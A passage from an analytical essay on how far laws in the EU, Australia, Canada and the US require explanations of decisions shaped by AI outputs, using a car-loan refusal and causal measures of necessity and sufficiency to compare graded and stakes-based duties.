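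Some of this goes beyond the text of Article 86. The article gives people a right "to obtain" an explanation, which suggests that they have to ask for it, and it's hard to see how an account of the system's role and the main elements of one decision would reveal that the supplier had trained the model on biased data. BEUC also concedes more than it needs to when its summary describes the right as covering decisions "based mainly on the output", because the article doesn't include the word "mainly". If courts read that word into Article 86, its test would move towards the one in *SCHUFA*, which required the lender to draw strongly on the score, and many applicants whose officers gave a score moderate weight would lose the right.

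An applicant would be unwise to count on the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, left the article's wording alone, and the general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But the law postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system in the legal sense and so has nothing to explain.

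### Australia's two lists

Australia's rule, which starts on 10 December 2026, most visibly sorts decisions by the AI's share. It is part of the country's privacy law, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces and which binds federal agencies, organisations with a turnover above A$3 million and some others. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper from May, sets out three conditions for the rule to apply. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must be reasonably expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse. The program must use personal information about that person.

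An organisation that meets all three must add to its privacy policy the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. A bank would list loan refusals made automatically separately from those an officer makes after seeing a score.

The official explanation of the law defines "substantially" as being a key factor in facilitating the human's decision, and "directly" as having a direct connection with it. OAIC illustrates the difference with spreadsheets. If a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely on the score to decide whom to answer first, the formula meets both conditions. A formula that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth is directly but not substantially related to the decision, so it doesn't qualify. Australia has adopted roughly the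 "key factor" test that California's regulator dropped from its draft.

The regulator's final guidance came out on 30 September 2026. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) describes the rule as covering programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. According to *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, a summary by HopgoodGanim Lawyers, borderline cases depend on how much the decision-maker relies on the output, whether she can override it and how closely the program is built into the process. The rule may well cover a manager who approves bonuses recommended by an AI tool. It generally doesn't cover an employee who has an AI tool summarise a document, unless the summary substantially informs a significant decision. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in *Automated decision making transparency under the privacy act* that the rule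 applies to decisions made after the starting date even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

The rule gives individuals very little. In the May paper, OAIC calls it "less onerous" than the scheme in Western Australia, where organisations have had to notify people since July 2026, explain the system if asked and let them request human intervention. The national rule doesn't require organisations to notify anyone, and it gives people no right to request information or contest a decision. A refused applicant can learn from her bank's privacy policy that officers use a score for loans like hers, but not what her score was or whether it counted against her.

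Both lists also require the same amount of detail, so a larger AI share moves a decision from one list to the other without adding to the explanation. The lists could still help a regulator or a journalist compare banks if organisations complete them, but OAIC's experience with a similar duty is discouraging. In October 2025 it reviewed 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that 17% (about four agencies) disclosed such use in the information they must publish. For 74% of the agencies, it couldn't tell from public sources whether they automated decisions.

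### Fitting the explanation to the context

Legal texts have to put decisions in categories, but *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), by Valérie Beaudouin, Winston Maxwell and colleagues, proposes a more flexible method. The first step is to consider the context, meaning who the explanation is for, how the organisation uses the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The second is to identify which technical methods of explanation are available. The last is to choose how much to explain about both the system in general and the individual result, taking the costs into account.

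They identify seven kinds of cost and hold that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its total costs. Explaining how a program sorted an applicant's documents by date costs something and helps nobody, while explaining how a program reached the score that decides whether she gets a mortgage could show that the bank has mixed her up with someone else. The consumer lenders' cost estimate for a dozen or so employment decisions a year would also count in this calculation, as a reason either to simplify the duty or to ask why lenders need the software for so few decisions.

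The method takes account of the AI's share indirectly, through how an organisation uses the system. A large share makes an explanation more beneficial because it gives the applicant more to correct. A high risk of harm could justify a full explanation of even a modest contribution by the AI, so the proposal partly resembles the view that the stakes should set the duty.

The method's weak point is the choice of who weighs the costs and benefits. A bank pays for the explanation while the applicant gets most of the benefit, so a bank that does its own weighing is likely to conclude that a short letter is enough. It would be safer for a regulator to apply the method to whole classes of decisions, such as consumer loans above a certain amount, and publish the result. This would lose some flexibility, but applicants would know in advance what explanation to expect.

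### Three letters about the same loan

Suppose a woman who takes home €2,900 a month applies to three banks for a €12,000 car loan. She pays €900 a month on other loans and started her job four months ago. All three banks refuse by letter, giving the reason that her existing repayments are too high for her income, but the rest of each letter is different.

At the first bank the AI's role was trivial:

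> Software put your documents in date order. It did not score your application or recommend a decision. A loan officer read the documents and decided.

At the second bank the AI output contributed:

> Software estimated a 9% chance that you would miss several payments within a year. Your existing repayments raised this estimate most, followed by your short time in your job. A loan officer considered the estimate together with your payslips and bank statements. Last year our officers approved 30 of every 100 applicants with a similar estimate.

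At the third bank it determined the outcome:

> Software estimated a 9% chance that you would miss several payments within a year. We refuse every application with an estimate above 8%, and no employee read yours. Your existing repayments raised the estimate most. If they had been €250 a month lower, the estimate would have been below 8% and we would have approved the loan. You can ask an employee to review the decision, and you can send us more evidence.

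The first letter saves her some trouble. She has no score to dispute, so if she thinks the refusal is wrong, she should take it up with the officer. More detail about the software would only distract her.

With the second letter, she can check whether the software has the right starting date for her job, and she can write to the officer. Writing is worthwhile because the approval figure shows that the bank does lend to people with her estimate. The figure also makes it more believable that an officer considered other evidence, since the bank would find it hard to claim this if its officers refused everybody above 8%.

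She learns from the third letter that sending better payslips to the loans department would not have helped, because nobody was reading them. She can ask for a person to look at her case, or pay off some debt and apply again. The €250 figure is the kind of information the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and only the third bank can truthfully say that meeting it would have got her the loan. The second bank could say how much the estimate would have fallen with lower repayments, but not what the officer would have done. The AI's share therefore affects what a truthful explanation can contain as well as how long it is, and this is probably the best practical argument for the graded view.

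Today's laws would not produce these three letters. If the banks were French public bodies, they would owe her the same four items in every case, if she asked. Under EU law, she could rely on the GDPR against the third bank and on Article 86 of the AI Act against the second, once that article takes practical effect. She would probably get nothing about the software from the first. In Australia, the second and third banks would have to update their privacy policies, but none of the three would have to write to her about the software.

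### When a true statement is useless

The second and third letters are useful because somebody wrote them with care. A bank in a hurry could write "An AI system supported the assessment of your application", which would be true at all three banks but wouldn't help her. The notice on a French decision can be similarly vague, because it need not show how much the algorithm counted. The Défenseur des droits concludes that even where public bodies meet their legal duties, the notices and published documents remain inaccessible to most of the public, who are left to make sense of them on their own. In a 2023 survey cited in its report, only 24% of respondents said they knew exactly what AI was.

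Stating the AI's share more precisely does not necessarily help. If the bank wrote that the score had a weight of 40% in the decision, the applicant still wouldn't know whether a better score would have got her the loan. Critics can fairly argue that the graded view relies on the wrong measure, because an applicant wants to know what went wrong and what she can do, and she can't learn either directly from the size of the machine's contribution.

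Supporters can reply that this is an objection to bad role statements, and that a simple check would remove many of them. A sentence about the AI's role is worth including only if the bank would have had to write something else had the role been different. "No employee read yours" passes this check, but "An AI system supported the assessment" doesn't. Legislators can build the check into the law by requiring facts about the individual case, as France does by requiring disclosure of the weights applied to the person's own situation. The Défenseur des droits also suggests letting people try the algorithm with different inputs, such as another age or family income, so they can see what affects a score without needing a technical description. This works best where the algorithm's output determines the decision, since the tool can't simulate a loan officer.

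Another part of the reply is that a role statement is not meant to be the whole explanation, since Article 86 also requires the main elements of the decision. Role statements also help outsiders check the bank. The Défenseur des droits notes that discrimination by algorithms often shows up only across many cases. To help outsiders detect it, the statements need to be specific and comparable.

The reply does not fully answer the critics in the case of the first letter. The useful part of that letter is the sentence about the applicant's repayments, which the software had nothing to do with. A duty that grows with the AI's share gives the bank no reason to include that sentence when the share is close to zero, even though she lost the same €12,000 loan as the other two applicants.

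## The view that the stakes, not the AI's share, should set the duty

Supporters of a duty based on stakes point to an applicant who was refused a car loan by a bank that used software only to sort her documents by date. She cannot buy the car, just like applicants refused by banks that used an AI score, and she has as much use for an explanation as they do. Supporters conclude that a legislature should decide which kinds of decision matter most to people and require the same explanation for every decision of those kinds, however much the AI contributed.

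Supporters of this view also argue that the bank is responsible for the whole refusal. The applicant dealt with the bank, which chose the officer, the software and the rules for combining them. A landlord who rejects a tenant on a letting agent's advice is still responsible for the decision. If a law requires a bank to explain only the software's part, the bank can leave the rest of its decision unexplained.

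The practical argument for this view is that it would simplify litigation. In *SCHUFA*, more than five years passed between the applicant's complaint and the CJEU's ruling, and the central dispute was whether the score counted as a decision. Under a rule based on stakes, she would only have had to show that a bank had refused her a loan. The bank would then have had to give its reasons, and to get them from SCHUFA if it did not have them.

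### Reasons in administrative law

Judges applied this approach to decisions by ministers and officials long before AI was involved. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but the House of Lords required them in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993). Four men serving mandatory life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set the minimum time each must serve. Trial judges had advised him, but he was free to depart from their advice. Lord Mustill held that the prisoners were entitled to know the substance of that advice and, if the Home Secretary had departed from it, why. He relied on the decision's importance to the prisoner, and on the fact that without reasons a prisoner couldn't tell whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct.

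The judges' advice played much the same part as a score does for a loan officer. The prisoners were entitled to know what the judges had advised and whether the Home Secretary had followed that advice, without first proving how much it had influenced him.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four children born in Canada, faced deportation and asked to apply for residence from inside the country on humanitarian grounds. An officer refused by letter without giving reasons. The court held that he owed her a written explanation because the decision mattered so much to her life. It accepted the notes of a junior officer, who had reviewed the file and recommended refusal, as that explanation. The notes were so hostile about her children and her mental illness that the court found a reasonable apprehension of bias, and she won. The duty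 to explain depended on the stakes, and nobody had to measure how much the recommendation had influenced the senior officer.

In *Vavilov* (2019), the same court applied the idea to what the reasons must contain. The registrar of citizenship had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. The judges wrote that where a decision affects someone severely, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes". An official who takes away someone's citizenship must therefore explain more than one who refuses a fishing permit, however much AI helped either of them.

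American law treats the quality of reasons separately from the amount of procedure. In *State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained why it rejected an airbags-only requirement. An agency must "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action", and courts won't accept reasons that its lawyers think of later. Because the case concerned a general regulation, it supports the argument that the decision-maker answers for the whole decision more than the argument for scaling the duty by stakes.

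The scaling comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. To decide how much procedure the constitution requires, courts weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
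3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the court thought the paper procedure was fairly reliable and he could have a hearing afterwards. An AI output can matter under the second factor only as a possible source of error. An unreliable score might therefore add much more to the case for safeguards than an accurate one, even if the unreliable score played a smaller part in the decision.

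EU institutions must state reasons under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of the right to good administration. Under the EU court's case law, the required detail depends on circumstances such as the content of the measure and the interest its addressees may have in an explanation. None of these tests depends on how much an adviser, a report or a machine contributed to the decision.

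### Where courts do ask who decided

Courts do examine influence when they decide whether the right person used a power. If Parliament gives a minister a discretion, the minister must not let someone else exercise it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English court quashed a refusal of permission to dig for gravel because the housing minister had a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although the housing minister had signed the refusal letter, the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A housing officer who refuses everyone a model marks as high risk would be open to the same criticism.

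A related rule stops officials from binding their discretion in advance. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a department to apply a fixed policy on grants as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. A public body can therefore use a cut-off, but somebody must be willing to consider an applicant who falls below it for an unusual reason.

These rules resemble the distinction between meaningful human involvement and token review, but the consequence is different. If the minister handed over his discretion, the court quashes the decision, even if he fully explains how he handed it over. The degree of influence helps determine whether the decision was lawful, but the duty to explain still depends on what the affected person stands to lose.

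Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, had to apply such principles to software in 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts. Some were sent far from home while colleagues ranked below them got the provinces they wanted, and nobody could tell them why. In April, in judgment no. 2270, the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which the ministry had to make understandable to the teachers and open to full review by a judge. The ministry had to exercise any discretion when it wrote the rule, leaving none to the software. In December, in judgment no. 8472, the court accepted that public bodies could automate discretionary decisions too, but required human involvement that could check, confirm or reject the result. It also held that the software suppliers' confidentiality did not override the teachers' right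 to understand the rule.

The court thus considered the machine's role when asking whether a person could overrule the machine, but it based the right to an explanation on the openness ordinarily required of public administration. The ministry would have owed the teachers an explanation of its ranking rules even if clerks had applied them by hand.

In the Houston teachers' case (2017), a US judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores from pupils' test results, and the city's school district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, the district did not verify the scores, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce them. The district would not recalculate an individual score after an error, because correcting one teacher's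 score could change others'. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores while they remained unverifiable.

The judge relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers, whom the government had dismissed over drug tests after a laboratory destroyed the samples. That comparison supports the stakes view because it treats the score as another kind of evidence that a person who could lose a job must be able to test. But the employer's use of the evidence still mattered, and the teachers would have had no such claim if Houston had used the scores only to plan training courses. That distinction decided *State v. Loomis* (2016), where Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a secret risk score in sentencing because the score was not the determining factor.

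### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government applies the administrative lawyers' principle through a points system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the degree of procedural fairness increases with a decision's significance and its effect on rights and interests. Departments must score each automated system before using it, and the score determines how much procedural fairness they owe the people affected.

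The directive sets a very low threshold for the AI's role, covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only show an officer a summary of a client's file. Colorado exempts such systems. The guide excludes clerical tasks, such as checking that a form is complete, and rules that need no interpretation, such as a minimum age set by regulation. The directive binds only federal departments, and according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), Canada has no general AI law that would extend the method to banks or private employers.

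A department works out its score with a questionnaire. In the current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about measures to reduce the risk, such as audit trails and consultation, carry up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that.

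Only a few questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment concern the system's part in the decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists their wording. A department must say whether the system makes the decision or only supports an officer, whether it makes assessments that need judgement or discretion, and whether it does something no person currently does. Most of the other questions deal with the clients, the consequences of the decision and the data.

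The explanation duty has fewer steps than the score. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a department with a Level I system publishes a general explanation of common results. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service must receive an individual explanation in plain language, covering:

- the system's role in the decision;
- the data used, their source and how the department collected them;
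- the criteria and the operations applied to the data;
- the output, with whatever the person needs to interpret it;
- the justification for the decision, including the principal factors.

Levels III and IV do not require a longer explanation than Level II, but they add other protections, most importantly that a human must make the final decision. This shows a weakness in the narrow view. If a legislature requires human decision-makers for the most serious matters but requires explanations only where no human decides, it denies explanations to the people with the most to lose. Canada's system avoids this because the duty to explain applies even when a human is involved.

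Officials considered linking the explanation to the system's role. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft of the guidance, included a separate scale for systems that only make recommendations, which required no explanation at Levels I and II. The 2023 directive uses a single scale for systems that recommend and systems that decide. A later consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the single scale but proposed that refused clients also learn how officers had used the system's output. Under that proposal, the stakes would determine whether someone gets an individual explanation, and the explanation would have to describe the system's share in the decision.

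### One score worked through

Canada's procurement department, PSPC, also runs the payroll for federal employees and has a large backlog of pay problems left by the troubled Phoenix computer system. It built an AI assistant that reads old cases, compares them with pay rules and recommends what to do. Staff known as compensation agents make every decision. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists the points for each answer, and the maximums come from an older edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

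| Risk area | PSPC's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 0 | 7 |
| Impact | 15 | 42 |
| Data | 31 | 44 |
| Raw score | 54 | 126 |

PSPC earned 38 of the 46 points then available for reducing risk, or 83%, so it could deduct 15% from the assistant's score. This lowered the score from 54 to 46, or 37% of the maximum of 126, which puts the assistant at Level II. An employee should therefore receive an individual explanation if an agent refuses their claim with the assistant's help, although PSPC states that it will not automate any decisions.

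Six of the 54 points concern the assistant's role, two for supporting an officer and four for making assessments that need judgement. Without them, the final score would be about 41, or 32%, which is still Level II. But the AI's share can change the level of a system that scores close to a boundary. A federal system for prioritising claims scored 30, or 24%, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, so it stayed at Level I. Three more points would have put it at Level II, where refused clients receive individual explanations.

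The table also fits poorly with the view that the score measures stakes. More than half of PSPC's points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses several sources or reads images. Effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances contributed a total of five points. Two of those were for health, which PSPC rated as a moderate impact because the assistant would reduce tedious work for PSPC's own staff. The current version still gives data the largest maximum, 55 points, against 52 for impact. The data questions may be sensible for managing a computer project, but they have little to do with how badly someone needs reasons.

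Immigration decisions show another difficulty. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to sort work permit applications by complexity and to approve the eligibility of routine ones. Officers decide everything else, including all refusals. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives a score of 52, or 41%, which is again Level II. The department answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. But on the questions about how the decision would affect applicants' rights and economic interests, it chose "little to no impact" each time, explaining that the tools never refuse anybody.

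That answer describes the tools, but the question was about the decision. A person who loses a work permit can lose her job and her right to stay, whatever the software did. A department that confuses the two lowers a score meant to measure consequences by counting the AI's share. The mistake is understandable on a form about a computer system, but it means that a rule based on stakes does not end all argument over the machine's role. Under the scoring tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which gives them little incentive to find out.

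IRCC says it must keep secret both its rules and the spreadsheets that show officers the triage result, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. It is hard to see how a refused applicant could then receive the criteria and output that Level II requires. IRCC trains officers not to let the triage result influence them, and in *Haghshenas* (2023) Canada's Federal Court gave weight to the fact that an officer had made the decision. But an applicant has little evidence with which to test whether the officer decided independently of the triage result.

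### Reasons for refusing credit

Courts developed the duties above for public bodies. A private bank usually owes its customers no reasons unless a statute requires them, as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act does. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough.

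The duty applies to officers and models alike, but under the official commentary on the regulation, the content of the explanation depends on how the applicant was refused. If a scoring system refused her, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, even if their relevance would puzzle her. The commentary gives the age of her car as an example. If she passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If her score fell in a grey band and an officer refused her after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's assessment.

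Under this rule, the applicant for the three car loans would get the officer's reasons from the bank that used AI only to sort her papers, the scored factors from the bank that refused everyone above 8%, and probably a mixture from the bank where an officer considered the estimate. Each lender would have to work out which stage she failed, which is far easier than estimating the AI's share as a percentage, and lenders have had to do it for decades. A separate law on credit reports requires a notice when a refusal is based "in whole or in part" on a report, the phrase at issue in *Safeco v. Burr*.

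The notice doesn't have to say which reasons came from the software, however.

The European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives her that information. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing" of personal data, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and have a person review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her, where relevant, that it used automated processing.

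"Involves" is a much lower threshold than "solely", and an officer's careful review does not remove the right to an explanation. The directive comes close to the stakes view because it covers a type of decision that matters and requires only that software had some part in assessing the borrower. It still differs from that view because a borrower whom an officer assesses entirely by hand can't rely on this right. Whether sorting documents counts as part of the assessment is also open to argument, so the bank that only put the borrower's papers in order might not owe her an explanation. But a bank that showed its officer a score can't plausibly deny that its assessment involved automated processing, which removes most of the argument about how much the score influenced the officer.

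### The Algorithmic Accountability bills

In the United States, Democrats in Congress have tried since 2019 to regulate important automated decisions in general. As *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes it, the first Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies with many users to assess systems that affect sensitive areas of people's lives. It covered both systems that make decisions and systems that help people make them.

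The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) focuses on the importance of the decision, as the bill has since its sponsors rewrote it in 2022. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to require assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes". An augmented process uses such a system to make a critical decision, meaning one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like work, housing, credit or health care. The bill covers any system whose result serves as a basis for a decision or judgement, even if a loan officer is also involved. The latest version, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in June 2025, takes the same approach.

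The bills would require companies to test their systems, examine how well people can understand and contest the results, and send summaries to the commission, which would publish some of the information. They would not require a company to explain its decision to the refused applicant. They would apply mainly to large companies, so an applicant to a small lender might not benefit even indirectly. The sponsors used stakes to choose which systems deserve scrutiny and left individual explanations to other laws.

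### Why individuals need reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that scrutiny by regulators cannot replace explanations to individuals. She bases this on informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests to those with power over them. People live under institutions they can't easily leave, such as employers, lenders and welfare offices. They need to know the rules these institutions apply in order to plan, and they need to know how the rules led to a result, and what is supposed to justify the rules, in order to object afterwards. An institution that withholds this information makes it much harder for people to look after themselves, and does so without good reason if it could have explained.

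A refused borrower needs to know the rules before she applies again and the reasons if she wants to appeal, whether a person or a machine decided. A loan officer who follows an unwritten rule of thumb leaves her just as unable to defend herself, so Vredenburgh's argument supports a duty that covers the officer too. It also gives a reason to scale the duty by the stakes, since being unable to defend oneself matters more when one could lose a home than when one could lose a discount.

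In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. A list of influential variables describes how a model behaves but does not show why its treatment of an applicant is justified. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, for instance by whether they treat people fairly.

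Technical evidence supports part of this view. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that common methods for identifying which inputs mattered to a model often give conflicting results. A bank could then choose between two lists of "principal reasons" for the same refusal, each produced by a respectable method.

Someone who holds the stakes view can accept Taylor's premise and still conclude that the bank should use a simpler model for decisions this serious if it cannot find out why its current one refused an applicant. She asks the bank to justify the refusal, and the bank chose the model, much as a minister chooses whether to act on advice and must not do so if he couldn't defend it. Supporters of opaque models will answer that this could deprive borrowers of a more accurate system, and that a fairer refusal without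 reasons may be better than a worse one with them. The disagreement depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a model it can explain, which will differ from one kind of decision to another. Testing outcomes also doesn't help an applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly, because a system can be fair across ten thousand applicants and still have her data wrong.

### The cost of full reasons, and what they leave out

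A duty that ignores the AI's share covers far more decisions than one that depends on it. An employer with 400 applicants for one post would owe reasons to the 399 it rejected, including the 350 whose CVs a manager glanced at for ten seconds. If the manager has to write a paragraph for each, she may interview fewer people or advertise less widely, in which case applicants as a group would gain little.

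Employers would also bear the cost of explaining decisions where no software saves them money. Lenders already complain about what Colorado's rules would cost them, and a law without any AI threshold would cover even more decisions. The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* includes such costs among its factors, so the objection is relevant in administrative law.

Part of the answer is to vary how reasons are given. Regulation B lets lenders notify applicants of their right to reasons and write the reasons only on request, and the smallest lenders can give them orally. The employer could tell all 399 applicants that they may ask, and explain only to those who do. Rejected applicants know they were rejected, so they can ask without first suspecting that software was involved. Legislators can also decide how high the stakes must be to trigger the duty, and might require reasons for a dismissal but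 not for every unsuccessful CV.

Standard wording is harder to prevent. Regulation B's sample form lists reasons for lenders to tick, such as insufficient income for the amount requested. Ticking a box takes little effort and the reason is often true, but the applicant learns much less from it than from being told in a letter that she would have got the loan if repayments had been €250 a month lower. The pressure to tick boxes grows as a duty covers more decisions.

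The other objection is that full reasons may not reveal the machine's part in a decision. All three banks could truthfully tell the applicant that her existing repayments were too high, and she would still not know that at one of them no employee had read her file. An officer who follows the score could also write sensible reasons drawn from the payslips that were not her actual reasons for refusing. Courts try to exclude reasons invented later, but they can do so only if a record from the time exists. In *Baker*, the department handed over the junior officer's notes. A bank that keeps no record of when its officer saw the score has nothing similar to disclose.

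Supporters of the stakes view can answer this objection by requiring every explanation to state the software's role, as the Canadian directive does from Level II upwards. The bank would have to say "software estimated your risk and an officer then read your file" or "no employee read your file". Its answer would not affect whether it owed an explanation or how much else it had to include, so it would gain less by understating the software's role than under either of the other views. It might still do so to avoid embarrassment or a rule such as the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, which applies regardless of the explanation duty.

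Requiring a statement of the AI's role complicates the stakes view. The applicant's right to reasons no longer depends on how much the AI influenced the decision, but an accurate statement of its role still does. If no employee opened the file, the bank can describe the role from its own procedures. If an officer read the file with the AI's score in front of her, someone has to say how the score affected her decision, and the size of the loan and the applicant's need for it don't show that.

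## What it means for an AI output to determine an outcome

A bank that has to describe the score's part in an officer's refusal must first settle what counts as a part. Laws and courts use "determined", "based on" and "influenced" for at least five different relations between an AI output and an outcome:

- The output was *necessary* if the outcome would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
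- It was *sufficient* if it would have produced the outcome whatever else the file contained.
- It was a *contributing factor* if the officer gave it some weight, even if she would have refused without it.
- It was the *largest factor* if she gave it more weight than anything else.
- It was merely *consistent* with the outcome if it pointed the same way, which can be true even if she never looked at it.

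An AI output can be sufficient for a refusal without being necessary for it. Suppose software refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 8%, including a woman at 9% whose debts are so heavy that any officer would have refused her too. The estimate was sufficient but not necessary, so on the but-for test the software did not determine the refusal, even though it made the entire decision. The reverse can happen at a bank where an officer sometimes lends to people at 9%. If she is undecided about an applicant and the estimate leads her to refuse, the estimate was necessary but not sufficient.

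People who want an explanation only when the machine in effect decides are relying on sufficiency. They object that nobody weighed the case, and this objection holds even if an officer would have agreed with the machine. The finding in *SCHUFA* that a low score almost always led to refusal is a finding of sufficiency in practice. Supporters of a graded duty need a concept that comes in degrees, so they start from contribution and have to find a way to measure it. But their argument that an applicant must know whether to contest the score depends on necessity, because she gains nothing by contesting it successfully if the bank would have refused her anyway. Supporters of a duty based on stakes can decide who gets an explanation without any of these definitions. They need one only for the role statement, where contribution is the natural choice.

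People's sense of the main cause is a poor guide for applying the "largest factor" test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites an observation by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré that when a human act and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people tend to pick out the free and deliberate human act. An officer's signature is such an act. In the AI studies the paper reviews, participants gave AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration but judged people and AI about equally in health care. A jury or regulator relying on intuition might therefore rank the influence of the same AI score differently in a bank than in a hospital.

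### A thousand applications

Suppose a bank's software checks 1,000 loan applications and flags 300 as risky. One officer sees the flags and decides all 1,000 applications. The first row below shows the refusals she would have made without the software, which nobody observes in practice.

| | Flagged (300) | Not flagged (700) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals without the output | 210 | 40 | 250 |
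| Refusals with the output | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Outcomes that changed | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The officer agrees with the software on 950 applications, refusing 270 that it flagged and approving 680 that it did not. She would have agreed with it on 870 applications without seeing any flags, presumably because she and the software respond to the same debts and payslips. Her *agreement rate* of 95%, the share of decisions that match the output, therefore makes her review look more like a formality than it is.

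The refusal rate rises only from 25% to 29% with the software, which understates the software's effect because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The flags turned 60 approvals into refusals, and the absence of a flag turned 20 refusals into approvals. The *changed-outcome rate*, the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the output, is therefore 8%. The 20 people who gained are unlikely to ask for an explanation, but the officer would have approved 60 of the 290 people she refused, or about one in five, without the software.

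These counts assume that the output only moves the officer towards its advice. If a flag sometimes made her read a file more carefully and approve it, the same totals would be compatible with as many as 180 changed outcomes and 110 refusals that she would not have made alone. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove more generally, in *Probabilities of Causation*, that data on how often things happen do not always determine the probability that one thing caused another. An assumption like the one above, which they call monotonicity, can help give an exact figure, and without it that figure is still a valid minimum. The bank can therefore say that at least 80 outcomes changed.

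Causal theory also separates necessity from sufficiency in numbers. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) reviews three measures that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined. For the flagged applicants in the table, on the same assumption, they work out as follows:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a flagged applicant whom the officer refused would have got the loan without the flag: 60 out of 270, or 22%.
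- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a flag would bring about a refusal where the officer would otherwise have approved: 60 out of 90, or 67%.
- The probability of both together is the chance that the outcome follows the flag either way, refusal with it and approval without it: 60 out of 300, or 20%.

The flag thus has a strong effect when the officer would otherwise have lent (67%), but it explains only a minority of her refusals (22%). A bank that wants its software to look minor can quote the lower figure and a critic can quote the higher one, and both would be correct.

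### When the score and the officer would each have refused

The officer would have refused 210 of the flagged applicants anyway. For some of them, the flag would also have been enough by itself if she had liked the rest of the file. Write S = 1 if the software's score counts against the applicant, O = 1 if the officer's own reading of the file does, and R = 1 if the bank refuses. When either is enough, the rule is

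R = max(S, O).

For this applicant, S and O are both 1, so the bank refuses. Changing only S to 0 gives R = max(0, 1), which is still 1, and changing only O to 0 gives R = max(1, 0), which is also 1. By the but-for test, neither the score nor the officer's reading influenced the refusal, which can't be right.

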